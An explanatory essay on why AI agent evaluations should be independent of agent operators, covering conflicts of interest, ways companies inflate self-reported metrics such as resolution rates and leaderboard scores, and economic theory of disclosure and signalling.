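# The independence of AI agent evaluators from agent operators

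## Who runs an AI agent, who scores it and who relies on the score

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps. It uses an AI model to decide on each step and tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company's database to perform it. Businesses buy agents to answer customers, write code and handle paperwork. Buyers need some idea of how well each agent works to choose among them, but often the only figures available come from the company selling the agent. An independent evaluator, by contrast, has nothing to gain from a high or low score.

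### The parties

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required four properties for its survey of 30 prominent products. A product had to work with little human oversight. It had to pursue a broad goal by splitting it into smaller ones, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without help. It needed write access, meaning the power to change something outside the conversation, and it had to cope with loosely worded instructions across a range of related tasks. A chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy doesn't qualify because it has no write access, but a system that looks up the order and sends the money back comes close.

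Most agents involve more than one company. The *developer* trained the underlying model, and the *operator* deploys and runs the agent and profits from its use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT Agent, but most products in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Sellers other than the big AI laboratories and the Chinese firms do not have their own models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "frontier companies" and the enterprises that adopt AI built by others. It points out that adopters rarely have the information from developers that they need to test a system in their own setting.

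The *scaffold* is the software between the model and the customer that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and retries. Two operators can rent the same model and get agents of very different quality, perhaps because one scaffold checks the order number before issuing a refund and the other doesn't. A score for the model is therefore not a score for the agent. It is also sometimes hard to say whose agent it is. HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers set up their own agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product, in which neither side can fully see what the other contributed. By the definition above, the business customer is the operator, though HubSpot also profits.

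The *evaluator* is whoever measures an agent's performance or safety and reports the result. The *relying party* is whoever acts on that report, such as a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a member of the public. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people adopting a model commonly use the reported results instead of running their own tests, partly because reading a report takes no computing power.

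### An invented customer-service agent

Suppose an operator sells an agent to online shops. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds up to a limit. The operator rents a model from a developer and writes the scaffold itself. (The company and all its numbers are made up.)

Before launch, the operator's engineers run the agent on 500 old emails and count 435 of them (87%) as resolved. A high count helps the product launch, and the product manager's bonus may depend on the launch date. The marketing team then puts "resolves 87% of customer requests" at the top of the sales page. The number is now an *operator-reported metric*, a performance figure that the operator measured, selected or published itself. Salespeople on commission benefit from it, and so do the founders if they are raising money that year.

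A furniture shop that gets 20,000 emails a month reads the page. Its head of customer service wants the agent, and she also gains a little from the high figure because she can use it to make her case to the finance director. The shop signs up, the operator collects a subscription, and the developer collects a fee every time the agent calls the model.

Nobody who handled the figure before the contract was signed had a reason to want it lower. The finance director, the customers and the support staff who deal with whatever the agent can't all have a reason to want it right, but they get involved late or not at all. If the real rate at this shop is 70%, the staff will have to handle 6,000 emails a month instead of the 2,600 the shop had planned for. The operator still hasn't lied, because the agent did resolve 87% of the operator's own 500 emails under the operator's own counting rule. The shop's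 results could differ from that figure for many reasons.

### Operator, customer or outsider

Conformity assessment means checking products against requirements, and practitioners classify it by who does the checking. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the first party, generally the supplier or manufacturer; the second party, generally the purchaser or user; and the third party, an independent body with "no interest in transactions between the two parties". It puts government in a separate category. StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* gives a similar list and requires the third party to be independent of both the supplier and the customer.

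The operator's test on 500 old emails is a first-party evaluation. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that a company assessing its own system has access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation was then more mature than independent evaluation. But the agency thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies "may be more forgiving" of themselves than outsiders would be.

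If the furniture shop runs the agent on its own emails for a month and has its own staff judge the answers, it is doing a second-party evaluation. This measures exactly what the shop cares about, but it takes staff time that a small shop may not have. The shop also has no particular reason to publish the results, so the next buyer starts without them.

A single third-party evaluation could serve every buyer, but somebody has to pay for it and somebody has to give the evaluator access, and the company under test is the obvious candidate for both. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three forms of outside evaluation at the company during a 2024 workshop: a network of testers whom OpenAI recruits to attack its systems, assessments by specialists such as government AI safety institutes, and wider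 research that OpenAI funds or joins. Outsiders do the work in all three, with OpenAI as host, partner or funder. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it.

An outside firm that the operator picks and pays is a "third party" in the everyday sense. It is much less clear whether the firm meets NIST's definition, because a firm that hopes for another contract has some interest in the outcome of the current one.

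### Conflict of interest without dishonesty

The standard definition of a conflict of interest, from the US Institute of Medicine, is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. A conflict therefore depends on a person's position. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states that it "does not require any specific behavior to occur". The operator's engineers have a conflict of interest from the day they are hired, before they run any tests, even if they are scrupulous.

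The medical idea of a conflict of interest applies to an operator's score when a buyer relies on it as a finding. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* confines the problem to people who make expert judgments on behalf of others. A doctor owes a patient an impartial judgment, but a seller doesn't owe a buyer one, and everyone knows how to read an advertisement. The definition therefore excludes much sales copy, including boasts like "delightful support". But "87%" has the form of a finding, and the furniture shop will plan its staffing around it. The operator's engineers are then doing the shop's measuring for it. The engineering association IEEE took this view in a comment that NTIA quotes, calling it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software.

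Critics of operators can have conflicts of interest too. Rumman Chowdhury told the Stanford workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", and Kalkar and colleagues, including Chowdhury, repeated the criticism in 2026. Chowdhury led Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and would benefit from a bigger market for outside testing. A conflict of interest doesn't make either her criticism or the operator's 87% figure wrong, but it is a reason to look for other evidence in both cases.

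The kind of stake someone has matters more for predicting their behavior. A *stake in the score* is any gain or loss that depends on whether the result is favorable, while a *stake in accuracy* depends on whether the result later proves right. The salesperson who collects a commission when the contract is signed has a stake in the score and hardly any in accuracy. An insurer that covers the shop against wrongful refunds is in the opposite position. It charges too little if it believes a score that is too high, and loses the business to a rival if it believes one that is too low.

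The operator has a stake in both a high score and an accurate one. A shop that finds the agent resolves only 70% of its emails, less than the operator reported, may cancel and tell other shops. The operator's stake in accuracy therefore depends on whether the shop can find out, and how soon. When an agent marks an email as resolved but the customer has simply given up, the shop may never notice, and the operator then has almost no stake in accuracy, however much it values its reputation. An evaluator on a fixed salary from a neutral source might have neither stake, which would leave it with no reason to inflate the score but little reason to be careful.

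### How much companies disclose

The best survey of what the companies behind agents publish is still by Staufer and colleagues. They screened 95 candidates and selected 30 products: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For each product, they filled in 45 fields from public documents as of 31 December 2025. They call the company behind each product the "developer", but many of these companies are operators in the sense used here, running an agent on another company's model.

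The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. It documented third-party testing for three (Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex). The other four fall somewhere in between. HubSpot's Breeze may be one of them, since HubSpot says that an outside firm tried to break into the system but gives neither the method nor the results. Only four products had a system card (a published account of a system's testing) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Nine reported results on capability benchmarks. Of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation, 135 were empty. Business platforms had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself,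 according to *Further Details* on the project's website.

Even when outsiders have tested an agent, readers may get the results secondhand. Under third-party testing, the Index's entry for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, cites a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in Anthropic's own system card.

These counts cover only what has been published, so an empty field may mean that a thorough test was done but kept private. The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The sample is also skewed toward large general-purpose products. An agent that only does customer service would not have qualified, and none of the 45 fields is devoted to commercial claims such as "resolves 87%". The Index therefore cannot be used to determine how many of those claims have had an outside check.

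*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for AI models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The collection draws heavily on public leaderboards, and most of these lone reporters were outsiders rather than the model's developer. The share of pairings for which the developer was the only source was highest on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same pairing, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings needed to re-run the test, and the developers filled in none. *Evaluation Cards* notes a weakness in its data, which is that the label marking a result as first-party or third-party is itself self-reported.

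Reuel and colleagues interviewed model developers and found that they gave disclosures about social impact low priority unless the disclosures helped product adoption or the law required them. If the same is true of performance figures, buyers will mainly see the ones that help sell the product.

### What a lone figure is worth

A *trust signal* is information that should change a relying party's estimate of how good or safe an agent is. Whether the 87% qualifies depends on a comparison that the sales page leaves out, namely how often a poor agent would come with the same claim. Call an agent good if it would resolve at least 80% of the furniture shop's emails. Then, by the ordinary rule for updating on evidence:

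odds that the agent is good, after reading the page = odds before × (chance of seeing such a figure if the agent is good ÷ chance of seeing it if the agent is poor)

Suppose the shop starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is good. If 90% of operators with a good agent could publish a figure that high, but only 30% of those with a poor one could, the ratio is 3 and the shop should raise its estimate to 75%. If 90% of operators with a poor agent could also publish one, the ratio is 1 and the shop learns nothing from the figure, even if every operator's figure is true.

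The value of a score that an operator publishes for its own agent depends almost entirely on what stops the operator of a poor agent from publishing the same score. Honesty may stop some operators, but a buyer can't judge that from a sales page. The others have to be deterred by expense or the risk of exposure. A reader therefore learns little from a score chosen by someone who profits from it, unless overstating it is expensive or detectable. This claim would be in doubt if operators' own scores closely matched outside measurements even when the operators had no reason to expect a check.

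## How an operator can raise a score without stating a falsehood

An agent's score is usually the number of tasks it completed divided by the number that count. Before the invented operator could claim its 87%, its engineers had to pick the 500 emails, set up the agent, decide how many tries it got, set aside any runs that broke, judge the answers and settle what "resolved" meant. Afterwards, somebody chose this figure over others for the sales page. Few of these choices have a single right answer, so an engineer could justify almost any of them. But an operator that keeps picking the option that gives the higher score can end up reporting a rate far above the one its customers will see.

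### Tasks, scaffold and computing budget

An operator can raise the score by testing on easier emails, for example by leaving out the ones with photos of broken furniture. Adjusting the agent for months until it could handle those particular 500 emails would also raise the score. An operator can choose easier emails without planning to, because old emails with a clear outcome on file are convenient to test on and are probably easier than the ones that ended in an argument.

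An operator doesn't choose the tasks in a public benchmark, but benchmarks come in versions. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. On their repaired version, 2.1, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking hardly changed. An operator that compares its own 2.1 score with a rival's 2.0 score could therefore gain as much as 12 points from the repairs alone.

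The operator also chooses the scaffold, which is the software that runs the model as an agent, and how much computing power the agent may use. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and scaffold because the scaffold affects performance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different amounts of computing resources and found a gap of 6 points between the most and least generous setups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used the same method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0.

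Giving an agent more time and memory usually raises its score, up to a point, but it also costs more money. An operator could test its agent in a setup that costs $4 per email and sell a version that costs 10 cents per email. The published score would be accurate for the setup tested, but customers wouldn't get that setup.

### Number of attempts

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task on each try, and the tries are independent. An operator that counts a task as solved if any of three tries works can publish a score of 78.4%, because the chance of failing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. If the operator required all three tries to work, the score would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. A customer who gets only one answer has a 40% chance of a good one.

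The higher score from several attempts is fair when a test or other check can identify the good answer before the customer sees it. A coding agent can write three patches and keep the one that passes the customer's tests. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), agents write scripts that make predictions from data, and the "best of five" method keeps the attempt that scores highest on a separate validation set. A customer-service agent issuing refunds can't choose among attempts this way, because each attempt affects the customer.

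The calculation also depends on the tries being independent. If the agent always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, its any-of-three figure is also 40%. Most agents probably fall between these two cases, so a reader who sees only the any-of-three figure can't calculate the single-try rate from it.

### Exclusions

An agent solves 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%. An engineer looks through the 200 failures, labels 50 of them technical errors and excludes those 50 from the total. The score is now 300 out of 450, or 66.7%, although the agent has solved no more tasks.

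Dropping a task is reasonable if the test machine lost its network connection, but not if the agent crashed the machine. The two can look alike in a spreadsheet, and engineers have more reason to look for technical faults among the failures than among the successes. In one part of *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, 23 of 180 attempts ended without a score, all because the agent's own script exited with an error. The researchers kept a record of every attempt and treated failures caused by the agent or the time limit as final. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing scientific work, averages every agent's score over the same 93 tasks and separates infrastructure failures from cases where the agent didn't produce something that runs.

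Commercial metrics have exclusions too. Fin, a company formerly named Intercom, sells a customer-service agent that is also called Fin. The agent runs on the company's own model, according to Salesforce (2026), which agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion. Fin is therefore both developer and operator. That summer it changed the denominator of its "resolution rate", the share of conversations that the agent resolves out of those it is involved in. Sher, in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, gives customers this example:

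| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversations counted as involving the agent | 750 | 500 |
| Conversations resolved | 250 | 250 |
| Resolution rate | 33% | 50% |
| Automation rate (resolved ÷ all) | 25% | 25% |

In the 250 conversations that dropped out, the agent was active but had no chance to answer. For instance, the shop's rules may have sent the topic to staff, or the customer may have asked for a person before asking anything else. Fin announced the change and let customers compare the old and new figures on its standard dashboards for about a month.

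The new definition is reasonable, because an agent shouldn't be blamed for questions it wasn't allowed to answer. But a shop planning its staffing needs the 25%, since its staff will handle the other 750 conversations either way. Anyone who compares figures from before and after the change may also see progress where there was none. Fin advertises that its average resolution rate has grown from 30% to 76% since launch, but the page with that claim gives no formula for either number.

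### Graders and counting rules

A lenient grader, whether a person or a program, raises the score by counting more attempts as successes. Zendesk, which also sells customer-service agents, uses a language model as the grader. If a customer doesn't reply for 72 hours, the model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions".

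In its marketing, Zendesk describes the resolutions it charges for as "independently confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model". The evaluation model may well catch mistakes that the agent missed. However, this is a first-party evaluation, because Zendesk runs both the agent and the evaluation model and earns money when a conversation passes.

The score depends on how the operator counts doubtful cases. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 400 customers confirm that the agent solved their problem, 250 stop replying and 350 end up with staff. If the operator counts only confirmed solutions, the resolution rate is 40%. If it counts every conversation that never reached staff, the rate is 65%. Some of the 250 silent customers were satisfied and didn't say so, and others gave up. If half of them were satisfied, the agent helped 52.5% of customers, a figure neither rule gives.

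The operator can then raise the rate further by excluding some handovers. If it leaves out 100 of the 350 because the shop's rules required them, the rate becomes 650 out of 900, or 72%.

In May 2026, Zendesk loosened its rule for calculating the "automated resolution rate." According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the company used to divide verified resolutions by all conversations. Now it also counts contained resolutions, which its own grader did not pass. If 1,000 conversations included 400 verified and 250 contained resolutions, the rate would rise from 40% to 65%. Zendesk told customers to expect an increase, kept the two categories separate on the dashboard and did not change its billing. It also applied the new categories to up to two years of old conversations, which keeps the trend consistent.

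### Paying per resolution

An operator that charges only for resolved conversations earns nothing when its agent fails, but it can still gain from inflated scores because it earns more when it counts more conversations as resolved.

Fin charges $0.99 per resolution. Intercom's additional product terms leave pricing to the pricing page or the buyer's order form and don't define a resolution, so the working definition is in the company's help pages. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines two kinds, both of which depend on what the customer does after the agent's last answer. In a "confirmed resolution", the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, for example by writing "Ok thanks". In an "assumed resolution", the customer leaves without asking for more help. For businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, a resolution is assumed after 24 hours without a reply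 from the customer.

Fin cancels the shop's charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. It also doesn't charge for answering a greeting or for asking a clarifying question if the customer never replies. But if a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution unless the agent detects the frustration and hands it over.

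The billing rule for customers who ask for a person is less clear. Sher writes that such a conversation is never billed, but later on the same page describes an exception. If the shop has set Fin to collect information before a handover and the customer then stops replying, Fin marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. The version for other helpdesks has no such exception.

Under Fin's rule, 650 of the 1,000 conversations above would count as resolutions and the bill would be $643.50, provided that the agent had answered all 250 silent customers and none of them came back. Charging only for confirmed resolutions would bring in $396. Other companies also leave out details like this when they describe the pricing. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the price as "charged only when a customer confirms the AI answer resolved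 their issue". Someone who read only that description would not expect to pay when a customer doesn't reply.

### Human help

An operator can also raise its agent's score by having people do part of the work. *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate*, by Dawn P, defines the rate as the share of conversations the agent resolves "without a human teammate needing to step in". It also says that a conversation still counts if a staff member approves the agent's draft or supplies the answer, as long as the agent sends the reply. An operator could therefore report a high automation rate while its staff approved or answered every email. Fin explains the rule, but a reader who sees only the percentage won't know about it.

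Presto Automation went further and kept its definition from investors. The company sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and it reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, a January 2025 order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that the rate covered orders completed without help from the *restaurant's* staff. Workers elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines and India, were entering the orders, and one executive had warned colleagues that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The first version of Presto's own technology needed one of these workers for every order, and a later version needed one for about 70% of orders.

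The SEC found the rates misleading because, without qualification, they gave the impression that people were barely involved. It also found that Presto's claim to have eliminated human order taking was false. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows that, at least in statements to investors, a number can be correct under a company's private definition and still be unlawful.

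### Choosing which result to publish

An operator can raise its agent's score by running an evaluation several times and publishing the best result, even if it measures every run carefully. Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of success on each of 200 tasks. The standard deviation of its score, roughly the typical distance from 50%, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 5.4 points, above 50%. The operator can then truthfully publish a score of about 55%, although another run would on average score 50%.

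Operators can select among customers in the same way. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* gives an average of 51% "out of the box" further down. Both figures may be right, but a typical new customer should expect a rate closer to 51%. Fin also states that its agent wins every head-to-head test on resolution rate, based on "independent testing conducted by Fin customers". That evidence probably leaves out businesses that ran such a test and preferred a rival, since they would be unlikely to be Fin customers.

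The best-documented case of selective publication involves scores for developers' models, not operators' agents. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

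Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels and then published only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

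The researchers then tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

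Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that every provider could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release since January 2025. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the gain. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. It also said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise.

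The point about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between two copies of the same model will publish the higher score even if luck alone put them 17 points apart. One pair of copies is weak evidence of how much companies usually gain, and Arena's criticism of the simulation is fair, so the size of the effect remains in dispute. The arithmetic of the ten runs still shows that choosing the highest score raises the published score.

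Arena also argued that private testing is good because it helps companies find their best model. That is right when the versions really differ in quality. But a company that tests 27 versions can then rank above one that has slightly better models and tests only one, so the ranking partly reflects how many versions each company tested.

Private tests also supply training data. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this result doesn't carry over to live votes from people, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge.

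Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of private versions tested at once, for example at three. Arena did neither. Its rules, last updated on April 30 (Arena, 2026), still allow companies to test multiple versions, limited only by the system's capacity, and to receive the results privately. Companies may also withdraw an unreleased model during testing.

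Arena has tightened other rules. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. In its original reply, Arena had promised this only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel. A company that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the tested one. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, as the researchers had asked. New votes remove the part of a score that was luck, just as an eleventh run would bring 55.4% back toward 50%, but they don't show the public how many versions a company tried.

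### What a report has to disclose

A reader can correct for most of these choices if the report describes them.

| Choice | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Where the tasks came from, who selected them, the benchmark version, and whether anyone tuned the agent on them |
| Scaffold and budget | Model version, tools and instructions; limits on time, memory and text generated; cost per task; whether customers get the same setup |
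| Attempts | Tries per task, how the operator combined them, and the single-try rate |
| Exclusions | Tasks started, tasks dropped and why, and the score if every dropped task counts as a failure |
| Grader | Who or what judged the results, by what instructions, and who controls it |
| Counting rule | The formula, the separate counts for confirmed, silent and handed-over cases, and the date of any change |
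| Human help | The share of tasks in which any person, in any location, approved, corrected or completed the work |
| Publication | Every run and version tested, with its score; for results from customers, the average and the range |

Raw counts are often more useful than explanations. If an operator publishes the counts 400, 250 and 350, the buyer can calculate both 40% (400 of 1,000) and 65% (650 of 1,000), however the operator defines a resolution.

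Existing standards cover part of the list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how they prompted the model, whether they used a method such as best-of-five, and what tools and scaffolding the model had. It requires them to report limits on computing resources only for full compliance, so a developer can meet the minimum without revealing how much computing the model was allowed to use.

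Academic benchmark papers have gaps too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave its highest score among agent benchmarks to AgentBench, whose paper clearly explains its tasks and weighting. But the paper doesn't identify the exact software environment or report costs in money or tokens, and readers have to infer that each model was evaluated only once.

The number of unpublished runs is the hardest item to check. An operator could fill in the rest of the table truthfully and still report only the best of ten runs, and nobody outside the company would know unless someone else had recorded them all.

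## When a self-reported figure is still informative

The furniture shop will never see how many runs the operator left out. It can still estimate how informative a high score is if it has a rough idea of how often operators report high scores for poor agents.

### Comparing a sales page with an outside test

As an invented example, suppose 30% of the agents on sale are good, again meaning that they would resolve at least 80% of the shop's emails. Operators of good agents publish a high score 95% of the time, and operators of poor agents do so 80% of the time by using easy emails, a lenient grader or the best of ten runs.

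Out of 1,000 agents, 300 are good and 700 are poor. 285 of the good agents and 560 of the poor ones come with a high score, for a total of 845. When a shop sees a high score, the chance that the agent is good is therefore 285 ÷ 845, or about 34%, up from 30% before it saw the score.

If an outside test passes 95% of 300 good agents and 10% of 700 poor ones, 285 good agents and 70 poor ones pass. The chance that a passing agent is good is then 285 ÷ 355, or about 80%.

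Good agents are as likely to have a favorable sales page as to pass the test, but 80% of poor agents have a favorable sales page and only 10% pass the test. Passing the test therefore multiplies the odds that an agent is good by 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5, while a favorable sales page multiplies them by 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. An outsider's test that passed 80% of poor agents would be no more informative than the sales page. An operator's own score would be as informative as the test if something kept 90% of operators with poor agents from publishing one.

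A missing high score is more informative because almost every agent can produce one. Only 15 good agents lack a high score, compared with 140 poor agents, so the shop should lower its estimate of the chance that the agent is good from 30% to about 10%.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on the sender's report. In the model's equilibria, where neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The reports become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

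In the simplest version of the model, the shop thinks every resolution rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the operator wants the shop to believe a figure exactly 5 points above the true one. That difference is enough to stop the operator from credibly reporting its exact rate, because if the shop believed the report, the operator would have a reason to add 5 points. At best, the operator can credibly make three vague reports: "low" for rates below about 13%, "middle" for 13% to 47%, and "high" for rates above 47%.

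Each boundary falls at the rate where the operator gains nothing by reporting one neighboring category instead of the other. For example, an operator with a true rate of 13.3% wants the shop to believe 18.3%. The shop takes "low" to mean about 6.7% and "middle" to mean 30%, which are equally far from the operator's target. If the operator wanted to add 25 points or more, even a report with only two categories would be uninformative.

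Most sellers want to inflate their scores as much as they can, so their unsupported claims about quality are uninformative. Their claims about which product suits a buyer can be informative, because full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out. For example, an operator that earns the same from its refunds agent and its order-tracking agent has no reason to recommend the wrong one.

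*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that hire other agents. The common protocols let an agent advertise that it can summarize a contract clause, but they have no field for how often it gets the summary right. Reliable and unreliable agents therefore publish the same advertisement. Reliability costs money, in computing power and careful testing, and providers can't charge more for it if buyers can't see it, so they stop paying for it. George Akerlof described the same process in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers offer the price of an average car, so owners of good cars withdraw and the average quality falls.

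Mittal's argument is theoretical, with no new measurements. It also applies better to an anonymous registry of agents than to a shop that can phone the operator and ask for a trial.

### Signals that cost more to fake

A trial is useful because an operator with a poor agent gains less by offering one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this condition with an example about education. An employer would pay 1 for one group of workers and 2 for a more productive group but can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers do, because they spend only 0.75 to gain 1. The employer can then tell the groups apart, even though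 education doesn't make anyone in the example better at the job.

An expensive signal is informative only if sending it is less worthwhile for the operator of a poor agent. A lavish product launch costs the same whether the agent is good or poor, so it doesn't help buyers tell which it is. A free one-month trial on the shop's own emails does. Suppose the trial costs the operator $2,000 and a contract brings in $10,000. If 60% of shops keep a good agent after the trial, its operator spends about $3,300 per contract won. If only 10% keep a poor one, its operator spends $20,000 per contract and should not offer trials.

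A self-reported high score on a public benchmark is somewhat informative. It takes work to achieve, but an operator that can tune its agent on the published tasks may be able to raise the score without making the agent better.

### Why silence should expose poor agents

Economic theory predicts that self-reported figures are much more informative when buyers can check them. Suppose four agents have true resolution rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and their operators can publish the rate or stay silent but can't lie. If all four stay silent, buyers assume the average, 75%. The operators at 90% and 80% do better by publishing. The average of the remaining two is 65%, so the operator at 70% publishes too. Only the operator at 60% is still silent, so buyers can infer its rate.

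Economists call this *unraveling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it works even with a single seller. If a box that could hold 100 apples is labeled "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same logic, "up to 86%" should not reassure anyone, because it gives a maximum but no minimum. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer treats anything missing as very unfavorable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

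Real markets often don't unravel this way. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research and makes the lack of unraveling one of its main questions. If the market for agents did unravel, nobody would need to require disclosure, and an empty field in the AI Agent Index would show that the developer had something unfavorable to hide.

### Premises that fail for agents

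**The buyer can check the claim.** Grossman's examples are the weight of a diamond and the number of oranges in a box. He excluded statements like "this will make the buyer happy", which no third party could easily verify. A claim that a customer's issue was "resolved" is almost as hard to verify when the only evidence is that the customer stopped writing.

**The buyer knows what evidence the seller has.** Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

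Suppose four more operators join the original four, with the same true rates, but have never run a proper test and so have nothing to publish. Unraveling now stops partway. The tested operators at 90% and 80% still publish, but the tested ones at 70% and 60% do better by staying silent. The six silent operators average 71.7%, and because the shop can't tell which of them are hiding a result, it reasonably assumes that average for each. Silence therefore raises the shop's estimate slightly for the operator at 70% and by almost 12 points for the one at 60%.

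Many agents are new and nobody expects their operators to have tested everything, so an operator that omits a figure can often believably say it never measured it. That excuse is less believable from an operator that charges per resolution, which must count resolutions to bill its customers. Grossman noted that if only a few specific facts matter, the buyer can ask for them. A shop could ask such an operator for its median customer's resolution rate last quarter, and could infer much more from a refusal than from the figure's absence on the sales page.

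**The buyer can take in everything.** Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results, and found that the seller shows the best ones. This buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many results exist and assumes the hidden ones are no better than the worst one shown. The furniture shop doesn't know whether the operator ran the test once or ten times, so it can't make this correction.

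A self-reported figure is still informative when the buyer is suspicious enough of what the seller leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' guesses about how receivers would react were right on average. A shop that buys one agent every few years gets very little such feedback.

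Grossman warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly. Good evidence about an agent may require paying people to judge hundreds of conversations, or removing private details from customers' emails before anyone else reads them. A small operator with a good agent may stay silent because it can't afford to produce that evidence.

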